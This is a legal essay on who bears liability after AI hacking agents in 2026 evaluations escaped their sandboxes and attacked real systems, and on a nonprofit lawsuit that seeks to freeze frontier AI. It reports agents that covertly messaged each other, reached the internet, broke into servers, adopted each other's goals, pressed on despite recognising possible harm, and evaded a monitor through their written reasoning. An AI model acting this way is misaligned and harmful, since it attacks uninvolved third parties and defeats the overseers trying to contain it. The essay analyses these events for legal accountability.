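In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards off. Each agent had to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. While looking for answers there, they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems but continued after another posted "GO", while others refused to take part.

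OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company added a fourth in September. In each test, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

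| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in containment | A service for installing software could reach the internet, and agents exploited unknown flaws in it | Test machines had an open internet connection, after a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular |
| First sign that anyone noticed | Late May, when a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 23 July, during the company's review |
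| Discovery of the break-ins | An alert on 19 July, which staff linked to Hugging Face the next day | 24 July for three, August for the fourth, which dated from January |
| Conclusion about the models | They cheated, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals | At first, mainly an operational failure; by September, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" |

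After running experiments, Anthropic changed its July conclusion that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from what the model said. Courts should be equally wary of treating an agent's written reasoning as an admission of intent.

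### Why hacking law fits badly

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 so that the offence would not cover careless or accidental access.

The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 to expose weak security. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't intended the damage. OpenAI's case differs because the company says it intended neither the intrusion nor the damage.

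A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI told its agents to hack, but the assigned targets were inside OpenAI's own test environment, where the company could authorise the access. The case would be very different if a manager had watched the agents enter Hugging Face's servers and let them continue. OpenAI says it began stopping the tests on the day of the alert.

An AI agent can't supply the intent that a company lacks, because the law doesn't treat an AI model as a person. Under criminal law's "innocent agent" rule, someone who sends a child to steal is guilty of the theft, but only because they intended it. California's AB 316 stops a company from using the model's autonomy as a defense, but it doesn't make accidental harm intentional.

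Victims can also sue under the federal statute, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must still prove that the access was intentional, and Congress barred claims under the statute for "negligent design or manufacture" of software. California's hacking law requires knowing access, and Britain's requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Victims will therefore probably have to rely on other areas of law.

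### Negligence in containment

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. If each of the six cost outsiders $500,000, the total loss would be $3 million, or about $21 a run. Under the Hand formula, a precaution that prevented the break-ins would then be worth up to $21 a run, and an automated check of whether a test machine can reach the internet costs far less than that. Anthropic didn't know these figures in advance, but it was running hacking tests with its usual cyber safeguards off. Those tests were safe only if the machines couldn't reach the internet, and a reasonable company would probably have checked that they couldn't.

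Anthropic would struggle to blame Irregular for the open connection, because it acknowledged in its report that both companies could have checked the connection, monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

OpenAI has a stronger defence on containment than on monitoring, because it had tested the environment and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The company already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its lawyers could object that this version may be better than the one available in July, so questions for discovery would include what the older version could detect.

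Leaving out other safeguards is easier to defend, because the tests had a sensible purpose, which was to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in this kind of test. Testing without these safeguards makes strong containment more important.

The type of loss could also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for purely financial losses after a gas leak drove away their customers. If an intrusion costs a victim only staff time and investigators' fees, the developer will cite that case. Hugging Face could reply that the agents entered its servers, whereas the gas company had not damaged the businesses' property.

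### Recklessness after the first warning

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to describe a model that keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm. Legal recklessness would depend on what people at Anthropic knew. The company says its staff did not know about the open connection, and it stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious runs. Legal recklessness would be hard to prove on those facts. However, Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, so it could hardly call it unforeseeable.

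The late-May sighting, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, strengthens the case against OpenAI. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

If that is true, OpenAI had the same problem as Larkin, where the tester knew of the danger and the person in charge did not. A California court could probably treat the company as knowing what the first team saw, which would help a negligence claim. To get punitive damages, a plaintiff would need to show that an officer or managing agent had heard about the escapes and approved the restart anyway. The outage is weaker evidence, because staff may have seen it as an ordinary security fault.

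Outside investigators may not settle this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the late-May sighting, so a plaintiff would still want the first team's messages and any reply.

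The training records also bear on what the company could have known. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found the pattern afterwards. Had someone noticed it at the time, the company would have known before July that the model was learning to do this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model used key material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator login. One escape can therefore make the next easier, which is a good reason to stop the tests after the first.

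After 21 July, every major developer had notice that agents could break out of a test and attack strangers. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs list later reports of agents getting into an Australian government health database, trying to hack a university library in New Mexico and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. When each incident happened matters more than when it was reported. An incident from August could support a claim of recklessness because it came after the July warning, but a June incident that surfaced in September is weak evidence of how a company responded to that warning.

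### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities carry strict liability even when no product is defective. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts have applied similar rules to blasting and fumigation with poison gas. Under section 20 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

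Few organisations test hacking agents without safeguards, so the practice isn't in common use. The requirement of "physical harm" is harder to meet, because it means injury to people or damage to tangible property, and stolen data probably wouldn't count. An agent that disabled a hospital's equipment would be a much stronger case.

Reasonable care might also have prevented the incidents. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Posner refused to impose strict liability after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. This is a reason not to impose strict liability, but saying it comes close to admitting negligence. A company that instead says no precaution could have worked strengthens the case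 that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

An older rule about animals offers a middle course. The owner of a tiger is strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, if it escapes and injures someone. A dog's owner is traditionally strictly liable only if they already knew that the dog was unusually dangerous. By analogy, a developer might become strictly liable for an agent once it knew that the model tended to escape its controls. No court appears to have applied the rule to AI, and it too mainly concerns physical injury.

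Krook would use criminal law instead, with strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risk. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but courts could also punish a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, so large fines would be easier to justify than prison sentences.

### Answering for the goal

Hilbert would start with whoever chose the model's goal. He compares a model in training to an employee who gets targets instead of detailed instructions. Such an employee chooses the method but is still following orders. He also mentions a hacking agent that left its test environment and took about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, "all in an attempt to score higher in its evaluation".

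The view fits the first stage of OpenAI's incident well. The company had trained its agents in a way that reinforced probing, then asked them to exploit software and gave them tasks that none of its models had solved. Breaking into an outside computer was only slightly different from the method the company had assigned.

It fits the later stages less well. Many agents already had the correct flag but kept attacking because they thought the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so days of hacking could not have improved their scores. Other agents abandoned their own tasks to collect credentials for the group. People at OpenAI had set the original goal, but agents were passing new ones to each other.

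An employer would ordinarily be liable for a human hacker who went too far while doing an assigned job. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, however, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent in the legal sense. Courts could extend employer liability to programs by analogy, which would help victims get compensation but wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

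Hilbert also cites a case in which parents' duty to supervise their child grew once they had notice that the child had bullied another online. This comparison is more useful for assessing OpenAI, because under it, what the company did after the late-May sighting matters.

### The suit against five AI companies

Four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the groups want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on that date. The groups also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI.

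The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
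- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. To sue under the statute, they must have lost money or property themselves. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

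The argument about knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies' agents have already escaped and attacked outside computers.
2. The companies don't fully understand their models, and they know that the models don't consistently act as intended.
3. They therefore know that they have no reliable way to prevent harm.
4. Their own leaders say that the harm could include the end of civilisation.
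5. They keep making the models more capable without a realistic plan to protect the public.
6. They are therefore knowingly endangering the public, and a court should stop them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely admitted the first premise for their own agents. But one company's report doesn't prove what another company knew, so the plaintiffs will need separate evidence against each defendant. Not every claim requires proof of knowledge. A practice can be unfair whatever the company knew, but if the plaintiffs argue that the hacking was unlawful under the federal statute, they will have to prove intentional access. Knowledge may matter most to the nuisance claim, as it did in California's lead paint case.

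The quotations from executives are the weakest evidence. Sam Altman said in 2015, years before ChatGPT, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, last year put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, but his estimate covers every developer's models and every way of misusing them.

Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' claims, so the passage doesn't show that anyone expected a particular accident. It does give the plaintiffs a good argument for acting before a disaster happens. If a disaster would cost more than the company and its insurers could ever pay, the threat of damages can't properly deter the company.

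The incident reports are much better evidence of knowledge. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at a simulated version of one incident, and that two newer models did so in about 30%. Those figures concern specific models and a specific kind of harm, although Anthropic doubts how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

### Responses and inquiries

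Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Earlier, after Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause could weaken the case for an urgent order, but it also shows that training can be paused.

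Besides the FTC's October demands, the EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents, a wider remit than OpenAI gave for its own review.

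### Does candour prove knowledge?

Suppose Larkin's chief executive tells a conference that AI might destroy civilisation. A week later, the company's head of security emails her that test agents have reached the internet twice and that she should stop the tests. Her speech shows only a general belief about AI, but ignoring the email could be reckless because the head of security has identified a fault, a likely harm and a precaution.

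The companies will say that nearly all the plaintiffs' quotations resemble the speech. This is a strong reply to any claim that the companies intended a particular break-in. It is a weaker reply to a request for an injunction, because the court would be assessing future risk and wouldn't need to identify the next victim.

Hetzscholdt makes a different objection, that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control. Doctors prescribe drugs whose effects they can't fully predict, because regulators and manufacturers can test and monitor the drugs. The evidence on control is mixed. Anthropic's new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour in the company's incidents. But another of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

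Even if the plaintiffs prove knowledge, they may not get the very broad remedy they want. California judges sometimes decline to decide unfair competition claims that would make them regulators of a complex industry, and the companies will probably ask the court to do so here. The companies also face the opposite complaint in a separate suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny.

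The most serious objection may be that lawsuits could discourage disclosure. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without its report. If such reports mainly help people sue, the next company has a reason not to search its records, just as Larkin had a reason not to test.

A public warning still shouldn't protect a company from liability, because a developer could then announce a danger and carry on as before. US aviation law offers a compromise. In suits for damages, lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. A legislature could similarly keep a developer's analysis of an incident out of court while leaving the logs, messages and test results open to discovery. Companies would have less to fear from explaining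 what went wrong, and victims could still find out who knew about it.
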